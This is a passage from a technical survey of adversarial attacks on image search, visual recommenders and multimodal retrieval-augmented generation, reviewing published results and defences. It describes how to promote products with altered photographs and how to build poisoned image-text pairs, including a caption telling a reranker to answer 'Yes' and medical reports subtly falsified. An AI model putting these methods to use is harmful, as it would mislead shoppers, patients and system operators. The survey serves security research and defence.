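Bai and colleagues also compared DHTA with an attack that matches the continuous features just before the hashing layer. With 32 bits on ImageNet, the feature attack reached a t-MAP of 28.5%, compared with 77.8% for DHTA. However, the feature attack copied a single image, while DHTA combined nine. Copying the hash code of a single image is a fairer comparison, and this reached 58.3% on ImageNet. On the JHMDB videos, the single-image hash attack did slightly worse than the feature attack at 32 bits and much worse at 64. Both methods had to fool the same hashing system, so the results show which works better against hashing but don't show whether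 hashing is safer.

Short codes make it harder for a seller to upload an altered image that outranks genuine ones. In ImageBind, an image altered to match a text can be much closer to the query than any genuine photograph. In a hashing system, the smallest possible distance is zero, and the seller's image ties with any genuine image that has the same code. A 16-bit code has only 65,536 possible values, so many of the 193,734 photographs in the NUS-WIDE gallery must share a code with another. The rank of the seller's image then depends on how the system breaks ties. If the system re-ranks the closest matches by their full embeddings, the attack would have to work against both stages.

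A direct test of how binary codes affect robustness would attack the same network twice with the same gallery and budget, ranking images once by the network's continuous outputs and once by the signs of those outputs. None of these studies ran that test, and none attacked binary codes made from a large image-text encoder such as CLIP. Their results still show that hashing alone is not a defence against an attacker who knows the model's weights.

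## Product images altered to rank higher in recommendation and visual search

Recommenders score each item for a particular user, instead of comparing it with a query as a search engine does. They rely mainly on what that user and similar users have bought or clicked on, but many also use the product photograph. The seller usually supplies this photograph and can therefore alter it to make the product appear in more people's recommendations.

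### How a photograph affects the score

Most of the attacks below target VBPR (Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking), a recommender from 2016. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion*, give a formula for its score for user u and item i, which in simpler notation is

score(u, i) = α + βᵤ + βᵢ + γᵤ · γᵢ + θᵤ · (E fᵢ) + b · fᵢ

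VBPR uses a standard image classifier to compute fᵢ, the embedding of the item's photograph. From past purchases, it learns βᵢ, the item's general popularity, and γᵤ · γᵢ, its fit with the user. The last two terms depend on the photograph. The matrix E condenses the embedding, θᵤ represents the user's visual tastes, and b weights visual features by their appeal to users in general. The terms α and βᵤ are the same for every item for a given user, so they don't affect the order.

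A new product has no purchases, so βᵢ and γᵢ contain no useful information about it and its rank depends almost entirely on its photograph. This lack of purchase data, known as the *cold-start problem*, is one of the main reasons recommenders use images, and it also makes new products the best ones to attack.

If an altered photograph changes the embedding by Δ, the score changes by

change in score = (Eᵀθᵤ + b) · Δ

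Users have different tastes θᵤ, but b is the same for all of them. The seller can aim Δ at the tastes of one group, or at b plus the average taste to raise the product's rank for users in general. The second option is similar to making a hub.

### What the seller needs to know

Liu and Larson (2021), in *Adversarial Item Promotion*, tested attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- The insider knows the recommender's weights, including its vectors for users' tastes, and alters the pixels to raise the product's scores across all users.
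- The expert knows only the image network, and alters the pixels to bring the product's embedding close to that of a best-selling product, the "hook".
- The semantic attacker knows only which products sell well, and pastes a picture of the hook into the photograph. In one example, a shoe advertisement also shows a pair of Levi's jeans, with a caption about matching them.

Liu and Larson used data on men's clothing from Amazon (34,244 users and 110,636 products) and on second-hand fashion from Tradesy (33,864 users and 326,393 products). For each user, a conventional recommender chose a shortlist of 1,000 products. Liu and Larson then added a new product and ranked the list with one of three image-based recommenders, VBPR, DVBPR or AlexRank. DVBPR trains its own image network and scores a product from its photograph alone, and AlexRank favours products that look like the user's earlier choices.

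The table gives the hit rate HR@5, the share of users who had the new product in their top five, averaged over 1,000 new products. The pixel attacks had a budget of 32/255.

| Photograph | Amazon, AlexRank | Amazon, VBPR | Amazon, DVBPR | Tradesy, AlexRank | Tradesy, VBPR | Tradesy, DVBPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.11% | 0.17% | 0.10% | 0.03% | 0.22% | 0.11% |
| Semantic | 0.17% | 0.27% | 1.81% | 0.00% | 0.48% | 0.05% |
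| Expert | 0.36% | 1.50% | 6.46% | 0.02% | 0.48% | 3.84% |
| Insider | 83.0% | 26.8% | 72.1% | 94.0% | 7.8% | 27.1% |

Few sellers have access to a shop's internal data, so the insider results are an upper limit and the expert results are more realistic. Against VBPR on Amazon, the expert attack put one new product in the top five recommendations for about 450 more users. It was then nearly as likely to reach a user's top five as a product the user had chosen, which did so 1.9% of the time.

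The expert attack worked better against DVBPR, perhaps because DVBPR's formula lacks the terms βᵢ and γᵢ. An expert who matches the hook's embedding gives the new product the hook's image score, but in VBPR the hook also benefits from its sales through those two terms. However, DVBPR trains its image network on the shop's own data, so the expert would need the shop's weights, whereas a public network is enough for VBPR and AlexRank.

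The choice of hook also affects how well an attack works. On Tradesy, the hook was a grey coat that rarely ranked highly, so the expert and semantic attackers had little to gain by imitating it.

All these figures are for a new product that is already on the shortlist. Liu and Larson argue that platforms deliberately show users some new products so that those products can start to collect purchases. A seller whose product never makes the shortlist would gain nothing from the altered photograph.

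The budget of 32/255 is large enough to leave visible grain. Liu and Larson repeated the Amazon test on 100 products with smaller budgets:

| Attack | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, VBPR | 0.18% | 0.08% | 0.75% | 1.35% | 1.67% |
| Expert, DVBPR | 0.07% | 0.21% | 0.88% | 3.13% | 5.54% |
| Insider, VBPR | 0.18% | 29.3% | 31.6% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
| Insider, DVBPR | 0.07% | 0.49% | 3.91% | 37.1% | 70.4% |

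Against VBPR, the insider achieved most of the effect while changing pixel values by at most 4/255. The expert's main difficulty there is therefore knowing which embedding to aim for, and allowing larger pixel changes can't solve that.

Liu and Larson also tested an earlier attack, TAaMR, which alters a photograph until an image classifier assigns it to a popular category such as T-shirts. They ran two versions on each combination of shop and recommender. The hit rate rose in only five of the 12 tests, by 1.8 percentage points at most. A recommender ranks products within a category as well as between categories, so changing a product's category alone does little to put it at the top.

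The dishonest merchants in Liu and Larson's paper are hypothetical. The experiments used saved data from the two marketplaces, and the paper doesn't describe any real seller using such a photograph.

### From recommendation to visual search

AlexRank ranks products by the average distance between their photographs and those of the products a user has chosen before. If the user has chosen only one product, this is the same as a visual search with that product's photograph as the query. AlexRank therefore gives some idea of how the attacks might work in visual product search.

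The insider attack on AlexRank moves the photograph towards the middle of all the products that users have chosen, much as a hub moves towards the average query. It worked for 83% to 94% of users. The expert attack, which aims at a single real product, hardly worked. Hubs also do better when aimed at an average than at a single real item. A seller without inside information might get a similar target for AlexRank by averaging the embeddings of many popular products, though Liu and Larson did not test this.

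A central photograph probably has less advantage in visual search than in recommendation. A user who has chosen shoes, shirts and a coat has an average taste somewhere between them, and few ordinary products are close to it. A photograph of one shoe is a much more specific query, and pictures of similar shoes can match it closely. Hubs were also much less likely to rank first when the query was a photograph.

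The expert's method may be more useful in visual search. A seller who wants a handbag to appear when shoppers photograph a famous brand's bag can directly target a picture of that bag. Shoppers' photographs differ in angle and lighting, so it would probably be better to target the average of several pictures, as the best attacks on hash codes do.

### Learning from the shop's own rankings

A seller who doesn't know the recommender's weights can still experiment by repeatedly replacing a product's photograph and checking how the product then scores or ranks for an account the seller controls. Cohen, Sar Shalom and colleagues (2021) describe this attack in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*. They assume that the shop uses a public image network, and they use ResNet-50 in their tests.

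Let p be the pixels, f the embedding and s the score. The chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

∂s/∂p = (∂s/∂f) · (∂f/∂p)

The seller can calculate ∂f/∂p from the public network. The other part, ∂s/∂f, depends on the hidden recommender, so the seller has to estimate it:

1. Upload 32 slightly different versions of the photograph and record the score for each.
2. Compute each version's embedding on the public network and find the smallest vector g that satisfies ΔF g = Δs, where the rows of ΔF are the changes in the embedding and Δs lists the changes in the score.
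3. Use g in place of ∂s/∂f and change each pixel value by at most one level in the direction that should raise the score.

Repeating this step 20 times takes 640 uploads and changes no pixel value by more than 20 levels. Cohen and colleagues found that beyond 20 steps, noise began to show on the white backgrounds common in product photographs.

The embedding has 2,048 dimensions, so 32 measurements leave many possible values of g. Using 2,048 versions per step gave a single solution, but the attack failed. Cohen and colleagues think the exact solution fits those particular versions and does not generalise to other small changes.

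If the shop shows a ranking without scores, the seller estimates a product's score as 1 − r/N, where r is its rank and N is the number of products in the catalogue. The estimate is crude, but the method uses only the sign of the final gradient, so the scale of the scores doesn't matter. If the shop shows only the top of the ranking, the seller creates helper accounts whose purchases bring the product into view, then corrects for the effect of those purchases.

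Cohen and colleagues tested the attack on two Amazon catalogues, one with 455,412 clothing products and the other with 224,852 electronics products. They randomly chose 100 user-product pairs and tried to promote each product to its paired user. The table shows how often the product reached that user's top 20 recommendations on VBPR. Before the attack, the chosen products almost never ranked that high.

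| What the attacker sees | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| The recommender's weights | 91% | 60% |
| Scores | 58% | 27% |
| The full ranking | 53% | 27% |
| The top 1% of the ranking | 23% | 50% |

Product images improved the recommender's accuracy by 23% for clothing but only 2% for electronics, yet the attack worked on both. Even where images contribute little to recommendation quality, an operator therefore can't assume they are harmless.

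Surprisingly, the attack on electronics worked better with only the top 1% of the rankings than with the full rankings. The difference is too large to be chance with 100 pairs. The attack with partial rankings takes extra steps on a helper account, which may have given it an advantage unrelated to how much of the rankings was visible.

These figures are for attacks on a single user whose purchase history the attacker knows and copies into a new account. A seller usually wants to reach many strangers. When Cohen and colleagues targeted all users and let the attacker see only the top 1% of each ranking, the clothing product reached the top 20 for about 1.6% of users, or around 2,000 of the 127,055 in the dataset.

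Chen and colleagues object that a merchant is unlikely to know a target user's whole purchase history. Another weakness is that the attack needs many uploads, and few honest sellers replace a photograph hundreds of times. With 16 versions per step instead of 64, the attack on a single user reached a hit rate of about 50% after 240 uploads. An operator could make even this attack difficult by limiting how often sellers may replace a picture, or by delaying the effect on the ranking. Liu and Larson suggest preventing changes once a product starts to collect purchases, but that alone would still let the seller experiment before the first sale.

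### Making the altered photograph look natural

Chen and colleagues try to hide the perturbation with a *diffusion model*, an image generator that learns to turn noise into a picture in many small steps. Their method, IPDGI, first sorts product photographs into clusters. The hook, or product to imitate, is the most popular one in the promoted product's cluster. For example, a lotion bottle might imitate a better-selling bottle, which should take a smaller change than imitating an unrelated product.

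IPDGI then computes a perturbation that brings the two embeddings together and adds it to the photograph along with random noise. The diffusion model removes the noise, while a further constraint keeps the picture close to the original. Chen and colleagues expect the model to leave the perturbation in place because it learned to remove ordinary random noise. Like Liu and Larson's expert, the seller must know the shop's image network.

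Chen and colleagues tested IPDGI on Amazon's beauty and baby products with VBPR, DVBPR and AMR, a version of VBPR trained to be more robust. They report that IPDGI promoted products more effectively than earlier attacks and produced better-looking images than Liu and Larson's method.

Ling, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AUV-Fusion*, describe another approach, an attack called SPAF that transfers the visual style of popular products to the seller's photograph. They compared it with their own method, AUV-Fusion, which also uses purchase data. In their main test, the attacker knew nothing about the recommender or its image network but had the purchase histories of 10% of users.

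AUV-Fusion uses these histories to compute a vector that represents users' preferences. A small network turns the vector into a perturbation, which AUV-Fusion adds to a diffusion model's compressed version of the photograph. The diffusion model then produces the finished picture in 50 steps. The training rewards pictures that match the users' preferences and penalises those that look different from the original.

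The attacks promoted ten products with very few purchases. The table gives HR@5 on Amazon's men's clothing:

| Attack | VBPR | DVBPR | AMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.18% |
| Insider's method, without inside access | 0.12% | 0.03% | 0.37% |
| SPAF | 0.24% | 0.06% | 0.49% |
| AUV-Fusion | 2.05% | 0.11% | 0.95% |

AUV-Fusion did best in all three columns, but its 0.11% on DVBPR is about what unaltered photographs achieved in Liu and Larson's test. The two tests used different products, so comparing the same products before and after the attack would be more informative. On Tradesy, AUV-Fusion and SPAF were almost equal against VBPR, each getting products into the top 20 for about 1.4% of users.

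The purchase histories may also matter less than Ling and colleagues suggest. When they switched the perturbation off, HR@5 on VBPR was still 0.82%, more than three times SPAF's result. Redrawing the photograph with the diffusion model may itself have raised the product's ranking. When they attacked the Amazon recommender using purchase histories from Tradesy, HR@5 fell only to 1.88%, so the attack hardly depended on knowing the tastes of Amazon's users.

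To test whether people notice the changes, Ling and colleagues showed 100 participants 50 pairs of pictures for five seconds each and asked them to pick the original in each pair. Participants found AUV-Fusion's pictures harder to tell from the originals than those of the other attacks. But the expert and insider attacks used a perturbation budget of 32/255, so it was easy to make less noticeable changes than theirs.

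### Visible edits to covers and titles

A seller may not need to hide the changes. In *Beyond Covers and Titles*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied short-video platforms, which rank new videos partly by their covers and titles. In their attack, REAP, the creator can add text or stickers to the cover, change its colours, crop it and add three hashtags to the title. The attack tries 120 combinations of these edits, then uses 80 more queries to adjust details such as the position and size of the text.

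Wang and colleagues tested REAP on the public MicroLens-100K dataset, with recommenders that use CLIP or SigLIP embeddings. They aimed each video at users with unrelated interests and measured the share of those users who had it in their top 500 recommendations. With SigLIP, REAP raised this share from 1.5% to 15.2%, even after simulated platform processing. The same processing almost completely defeated a white-box pixel attack.

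On average, REAP raised a video by 32.0 percentile points in the rankings of its target audience. The creator doesn't need to know much about that audience, because the same search with random words gained 25.7 points. The video also rose 25.6 points for users outside the audience. The recommender apparently favours some covers and titles for almost everyone, as VBPR does through b.

Adding text is not enough. When creators copied a video's own title onto its cover, one of the recommenders ranked the video 10.3 points lower. The attack's benefit comes from searching for edits that raise the video's ranking. A creator without access to the real system can run this search on a different model, which still gained 24.0 points.

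Wang and colleagues then tested several defences on a SigLIP recommender that uses the cover, title and video frames. NDCG@10 measures the overall quality of the top ten recommendations, giving more credit to relevant items near the top.

| Recommender | Gain from attack, percentile points | Recall of new videos in the top 100 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 29.2 | 11.3% | 0.0475 |
| AMR | 2.4 | 14.9% | 0.0304 |
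| Training on REAP's edits | 16.4 | 11.4% | 0.0409 |
| Video frames only | 0.0 | 17.0% | 0.0210 |

Covers and titles improved ranking overall but worsened it for new videos. Wang and colleagues therefore propose scoring new videos mainly from their frames, with any text masked. The cover and title can add only a small amount to the score. Established videos keep their usual ranking, and the system merges the two lists by percentile. The defense cut the attack's gain by 81%, raised recall of new videos to 17.0% and kept NDCG@10 within 4% of the undefended system's.

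The defence depends on the creator not altering the video itself. It would be harder to apply to a shop, where a listing may contain only the seller's photographs and text. An operator could use buyers' pictures as independent evidence, but a new product has none yet.

### Training, cleaning and detection

AMR trains the recommender on perturbed image features so that small changes affect its scores less. It almost eliminated the gain from REAP but reduced NDCG@10 by 36%. AMR was much more vulnerable than ordinary VBPR to Liu and Larson's insider, who reached 74.8% of Amazon users on AMR and 26.8% on VBPR. The two recommenders were about equally vulnerable to the expert. Training on perturbed features evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to an attacker who optimises the pixels directly.

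Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, leave the recommender unchanged and process photographs before it uses them. They train two networks together to clean altered photographs and flag them. They train one to reconstruct the clean photograph from the altered one, and the other to distinguish altered photographs from clean ones, partly by comparing both with the reconstructions.

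In tests with VBPR on two Amazon datasets, Men and Fashion, the system reportedly protected recommendations against one-step gradient attacks and projected gradient descent better than existing methods did, and it detected altered images with high accuracy.

The attacks in these tests were untargeted, meaning they aimed to make recommendations worse in general. A seller who wants to promote one product would move its embedding in a particular direction, so the results may not apply to promotion attacks. Liu and Larson also warn that a seller who knows how a detector works can design the attack to evade it. An adaptive attack of this kind weakened Xiao and colleagues' detector for hash codes.

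Sellers can also avoid this defence by making visible edits. A photograph of shoes next to popular jeans contains no perturbation to remove, and honest sellers use similar pictures to suggest outfits.

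## Poisoned image-text pairs in retrieval-augmented generation

In multimodal RAG, a poisoned image-text pair has to be retrieved and then also change the generator's answer, because the user may see only that answer. In product search, a seller succeeds once an altered photograph reaches a shopper's top five results, because the shopper sees the product.

### The two conditions

Liu and colleagues, who developed the Poisoned-MRAG attack, write these requirements as two conditions. Let Q be the user's query, P the poisoned pair, D a genuine entry and A the attacker's answer:

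retrieval condition: sim(Q, P) > sim(Q, D) for every D

generation condition: generator(Q, P) = A

The retrieval condition is stricter than necessary. If the generator reads the top three entries, P can rank below two genuine entries and still reach the generator. The generation condition is too weak, because it only covers a generator that reads P alone. A generator that also reads a genuine entry may base its answer on that entry instead, so attackers often inject several pairs per question to displace the genuine entries from the results.

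For the earlier question about a photograph of the White House, the attacker might want the answer "Buckingham Palace". Liu and colleagues build the poisoned pairs as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes a description that supports the false answer.
2. GPT-4o answers the user's question with this description as context. If it doesn't give the attacker's answer, it revises the description and tries again. Most descriptions worked the first time.
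3. The attacker paraphrases the description to get five versions and puts the user's question in front of each, which brings the text closer to the query.
4. The attacker adds an image to each text.

GPT-4o stands in for the real generator, which the attacker can't identify or query.

In a *dirty-label* pair, the image is the user's own photograph. No other image can match that photograph more closely, so the attacker needs no access to the retriever. But a moderator might notice that the text doesn't fit the image, for example if it describes a photograph of the White House as Buckingham Palace.

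In a *clean-label* pair, the image fits the false text. The attacker uses DALL·E 3, an image generator, to make a picture from the description, then runs projected gradient descent on the picture to maximise the cosine similarity between the whole poisoned pair and the whole query. This requires access to the retriever's weights. Liu and colleagues used a perturbation limit of 32/255 and 400 steps, which took less than a minute per image on one graphics processor.

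A poisoned pair is called clean-label when its image and text match, but the text is still false. It also opens with the user's question, which would look odd in an encyclopedia or a product listing.

### Five poisoned pairs among half a million

Liu and colleagues tested both versions on two knowledge bases, InfoSeek with 481,782 image-text pairs and OVEN with 335,135. They chose 50 questions from each and injected five pairs per question. The retriever was a CLIP model fine-tuned for multimodal retrieval and passed its top three entries to the generator. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the attacker's, and the table gives averages over eight generators.

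| Knowledge base | Attack | ASR-R | ASR-G, average | ASR-G, lowest to highest | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | None | – | – | – | 94% |
| InfoSeek | Dirty-label | 100% | 98% | 96% to 100% | 2% |
| InfoSeek | Clean-label | 97% | 90% | 86% to 94% | 6% |
| OVEN | None | – | – | – | 81% |
| OVEN | Dirty-label | 100% | 94% | 92% to 96% | 4% |
| OVEN | Clean-label | 95% | 86% | 78% to 92% | 11% |

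ASR-R here seems to be the share of the top three places that poisoned pairs occupy, since it fell to 33% when a defence left only one dirty-label pair per question. At 100%, all three entries given to the generator were therefore poisoned. The high ASR-G shows that generators often give a false answer when all the retrieved evidence supports it.

With only one poisoned pair among the three entries, the dirty-label ASR-G was 54% on InfoSeek and 78% on OVEN. When five pairs were injected and the generator read more than five entries, some of them were unpoisoned, and the clean-label ASR-G dropped sharply while the dirty-label ASR-G stayed above 80%. With ten injected pairs per question, both attacks were again close to their maximum.

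Liu and colleagues also removed parts of the pairs to see which ones mattered. These results are for InfoSeek with Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Poisoned pair | ASR-R | ASR-G |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label | 100% | 98% |
| Dirty-label, without the user's question | 75% | 76% |
| Clean-label | 97% | 94% |
| Clean-label, without the user's question | 42% | 32% |
| Clean-label, without the perturbation | 31% | 28% |
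| Clean-label, without either | 1% | 2% |

The clean-label attack needs both the perturbation and the question, because the retriever compares whole pairs and each part supplies only some of the similarity. The large perturbation budget matters less, since ASR-R was still 89% and ASR-G 74% at 8/255. Liu and colleagues consider the perturbation hard for reviewers to spot even at 32/255, but they report no test with viewers.

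On two other CLIP retrievers, the clean-label ASR-G was 86% and 76%. The perturbations seem to have been recomputed for each retriever, so these figures don't measure transfer. The dirty-label attack, which uses no perturbations, stayed at 96% or above.

### Questions without a picture

If the user only types a question, the attacker has no photograph to copy. This is the case in MM-PoisonRAG, which Ha and colleagues presented in July 2026 at ACL, a leading language-processing conference. Their retriever ranks the stored pairs by image alone.

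Their *local attack* injects one image-text pair for one question. For example, a user asks how many characters are in the painting *Twelfth Night*. The correct answer is three, and the attacker wants five. GPT-4 writes a caption about a painting with five characters, and Stable Diffusion generates a matching image. An attacker with no access to the system injects this pair unchanged, while one who has the retriever's weights first runs the single-target attack on the image for 50 steps, with the user's question as the target. Ha and colleagues list the step size and the number of steps but not the perturbation budget.

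The table shows results on 125 questions from MMQA, a set of questions about images and text. A 2024 version of LLaVA is both the reranker and the generator, and the generator reads a single image-text pair.

| Attacker's access | Reranker | Poisoned pair reaches the generator | Attacker's answer | Correct answer, before attack | Correct answer, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.0% | 22.4% | 59.2% | 41.6% |
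| None | Reads images and captions | 55.2% | 40.0% | 56.8% | 33.6% |
| Retriever | None | 88.8% | 56.8% | 59.2% | 11.2% |
| Retriever | Reads images and captions | 74.4% | 48.8% | 56.8% | 19.2% |

Reranking made the attack more successful when the attacker had no access to the system, probably because GPT-4 had written a caption that looked relevant to the question. It made the attack less successful when the attacker had the retriever's weights, since the perturbation was made only for the retriever. When Qwen-VL-Chat, a 2023 model, replaced LLaVA, the attack without access caused it to give the attacker's answer to up to 46.4% of questions.

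These rates are much lower than those of Liu and colleagues, even though Ha and colleagues use a far smaller knowledge base. It consists of the images that the questions refer to, which for MMQA seems to mean a few hundred at most. But Ha and colleagues inject one pair instead of five, and bringing an image's embedding close to that of a typed question is harder than copying a photograph.

On WebQA, where the generator reads two pairs, the attack with retriever access got the poisoned pair to the generator 99.8% of the time, but LLaVA gave the attacker's answer for only 23.0% of questions. Ha and colleagues suggest that a genuine entry next to the poisoned one lets the model recover. This can explain only part of the result, because at most about 22% of questions had a genuine entry among the two. Before the attack, LLaVA answered only 26.0% of the questions correctly, so it may have been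 poor at giving answers in the form that the scoring required.

The transfer results on OpenCLIP help separate the effect of the perturbation from that of the picture. Without a reranker, unperturbed pictures reached the generator for 44.8% of MMQA questions and pictures perturbed for CLIP did so for 52.8%, so most of the success came from the picture itself. However, when Mistral-7B, a weaker language model, wrote the captions, the perturbation raised the rate from 24.8% to 69.6%. Those images also did better on CLIP than those from the earlier test, so the later test may have used a stronger perturbation.

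### One image for every question

Ha and colleagues' *global attack* uses the same poisoned content for all questions, to make the answers useless rather than to produce a particular false answer to each question. An attacker who has only the retriever's weights optimises an image to be similar to all the questions, which makes it a hub, and injects five poisoned entries. In the caption, the attacker claims that the image is relevant to every query and tells the reranker to answer "Yes".

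An attacker who also has the weights of the reranker and the generator injects just one entry. Its image x has to maximise a weighted sum over all questions Qᵢ:

λ₁ Σᵢ cos( f(x), h(Qᵢ) ) + λ₂ Σᵢ log P( "Yes" ) + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) Σᵢ log P( "sorry" )

The first term makes the retriever select the image, and the second makes the reranker keep it. The third makes the generator reply "sorry" whatever the user asks. The table gives the share of correct answers. When there is a reranker, it chooses from five candidates using both images and captions.

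| Generator | Attack | MMQA, no reranker | MMQA, reranker | WebQA, no reranker | WebQA, reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 59.2% | 56.8% | 26.0% | 26.4% |
| LLaVA | Five entries, retriever access | 8.8% | 8.8% | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA | One entry, full access | 9.6% | 18.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | None | 56.0% | 55.2% | 21.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Five entries, retriever access | 8.8% | 8.8% | 14.5% | 15.0% |
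| Qwen-VL-Chat | One entry, full access | 1.6% | 12.8% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Five poisoned entries can fill all five candidate places, leaving the reranker no genuine entry to select. A single poisoned entry leaves four places for other entries, so the reranker sometimes still selected the correct one on MMQA. The paper's headline result, 0% accuracy from one poisoned entry, comes from Qwen-VL-Chat on WebQA with full access to all three components.

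The full-access attack is also fragile. When LLaVA reranked with access to captions and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers, accuracy on MMQA fell only from 51.2% to 46.4%. Ha and colleagues think one image is harder to optimise for two different models. The global images made for CLIP also transferred less well to other retrievers than the local ones did. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) reports a similar limit for document images, where universal attacks succeeded only with white-box access.

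A person can also easily spot the global images. They start from random noise instead of a photograph, so a perturbation budget would not make them look normal. This weakness may be avoidable, since Zhang and colleagues made hubs from ordinary photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

### Changing only the caption

Ha and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could rely on a false caption without altering the image's pixels. When the image was blank or irrelevant, the poisoned pair never reached the generator, as one would expect from a retriever that ignores captions.

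Without a reranker, the false caption paired with a copy of the genuine image reached the generator for 43.2% of MMQA questions. Yet LLaVA gave the attacker's answer for only 4.8% of questions and the correct answer for 60.0%, about the same as before the attack.

This seems to contradict the dirty-label results, where generators accepted false text next to a genuine photograph. The kind of question may explain the difference. Many of Ha and colleagues' example questions are about something visible, such as the number of figures in a painting, so the genuine image contains the answer. InfoSeek questions are about facts that a picture usually doesn't show, so the generator has to rely on the text.

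The failure of text-only poisoning is therefore specific to this pipeline and these questions. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) reports success rates of up to 91% from changing only the text attached to images. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that an attacker can manipulate the text without changing the image.

### Knowing the question and getting into the index

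Both local attacks assume the attacker knows the user's question. This is plausible for a common question about a famous building or a popular product. The dirty-label attack also assumes the attacker has the user's photograph, which is realistic if the user copied it from a public web page but not if the user has just taken it.

Rewording the questions somewhat doesn't stop the attack. When Liu and colleagues reworded the InfoSeek questions but kept the photographs, ASR-G fell only from 98% to 95% for the dirty-label attack, and from 94% to 74% for the clean-label attack. Replacing each photograph with another of the same subject would be a more informative test. A second picture of the White House would probably still be close to the first, but the poisoned pair would lose the advantage of an exact image match.

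The attacker's entries also have to get into the knowledge base. In both studies, the researchers added them directly to a research dataset. A real attacker would have to publish them where the operator collects data and get them past any review. Liu and colleagues designed clean-label pairs with moderated sites such as Wikipedia in mind. A company that indexes only its own documents would be much harder to attack from outside than one that indexes the public web.

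### Poisoning medical records without knowing the query

Attackers are unlikely to have a patient's X-ray in advance, so *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that they know the query. The attack targets a system that compares a patient's image with stored images and gives the generator the reports paired with the closest matches.

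The attacker needs a sample of the knowledge base instead, and uses it as follows:

1. Sort the sample's image embeddings into 40 clusters.
2. In each cluster, average the embeddings of the 50 images closest to the centre.
3. Choose a separate medical image that is already near this average, and perturb it for 500 steps at a budget of 16/255 to bring it closer.
4. Pair it with a subtly false report and add it to the knowledge base.

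Each image is a hub for its own cluster, which helps it compete with the many genuine X-rays that look much alike.

Because an obvious error in the report might conflict with the generator's medical knowledge, GPT-5 rewrites a genuine report so that the change looks like ordinary clinical disagreement. The rewritten report might describe an acute finding as chronic, or recommend a scan in six months instead of immediately. This attacker wants to make diagnoses worse in general, whereas Liu and colleagues' attacker chooses the answer to each query.

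Yang and colleagues define retrieval success as the share of queries with at least one poisoned entry in the top k results. Retrieval success on the IU-XRay collection of chest X-rays, with a CLIP retriever, was 32.6% for the top result, 60.7% for the top three and 75.9% for the top five. The 40 poisoned entries made up less than 1% of the knowledge base, so a random ranking would have put one of them first for less than 1% of queries.

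The damage to the answers was smaller. In tests where the generator read only the top result, performance fell by 8.78% on average over five generators and several medical tasks. With GPT-5 Chat and a SigLIP retriever, the score for classifying colorectal tissue in the MHIST dataset fell from 67.0% to 55.4%, but the score on yes/no questions about IU-XRay images fell only from 91.8% to 91.0%. These scores are adjusted so that guessing gets 0%.

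The attack avoids one strong assumption but relies on others. The test queries came from the same datasets as the knowledge base, so the attacker's sample represented them very well. Images from another hospital or type of scanner might fall outside the clusters. An attacker without the retriever's weights has to estimate the gradient from repeated similarity measurements, which a hospital system may not provide. With them, the attack worked about as well as with white-box access and took around three hours for all 40 images.

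Yang and colleagues also asked two doctoral candidates in medicine to find the poisoned reports among 200. They scored the results by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of poisoned reports found with the share of flagged reports that were poisoned. Their average score was 0.09 when two reports were poisoned and 0.49 when 20 were. The test was small and covered only the text, so it doesn't show whether a radiologist would notice the perturbed images.

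### Do newer generators believe what they retrieve?

Most of the highest success rates come from older generators. Liu and colleagues tested models available by early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Ha and colleagues used models from 2023 and 2024. Ha and colleagues also kept only questions that both of their generators answered wrongly without retrieval, so the generators had little knowledge of their own with which to reject a false entry.

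The medical study used newer models and gives some idea of how much a generator's own knowledge helps. The table shows GPT-5 Chat's adjusted scores. The last column covers only queries where the retriever returned a poisoned entry, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

| Task | No retrieval | Retrieval, no attack | Poisoned entry retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, IU-XRay | 88.3% | 93.9% | 87.4% |
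| Yes/no questions, MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays | 61.3% | 73.2% | 50.0% |
| Colorectal tissue, MHIST | 31.4% | 69.2% | 30.0% |
| Tumour detection, PCam | 13.1% | 37.2% | 1.0% |

A poisoned entry did little more than cancel the benefit of retrieval where GPT-5 Chat did well without it, but the loss was much larger where the model depended on retrieval. This is a problem for operators, who add retrieval mainly for questions the model can't answer alone.

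However, a generator can still be misled when it already knows the answer. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the false information in the image itself and reports an average success rate above 60%, even against models that could answer correctly without retrieval.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested poisoned text on newer models in 15 scenarios. The attacks succeeded in 46.7% of them with GPT-5.3, 60.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% with Llama 4. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, they succeeded in 53.3%, only one scenario more than with GPT-5.3.

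## Poisoned entries that need no pixel perturbation

Suppose a company sells a handbag only in black and tan. Someone uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of the bag in green and uploads it to a shopping site. A shopper who searches for the bag in green will probably find this picture near the top of the results, and an assistant that answers from retrieved images may say that a green version exists.

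The picture shows a green handbag, and the encoder correctly places its embedding close to that of "a green handbag". The picture is misleading because the seller's bag is black. If the seller had instead perturbed a photograph of the black bag to match the same query, the encoder would have misrepresented the photograph.

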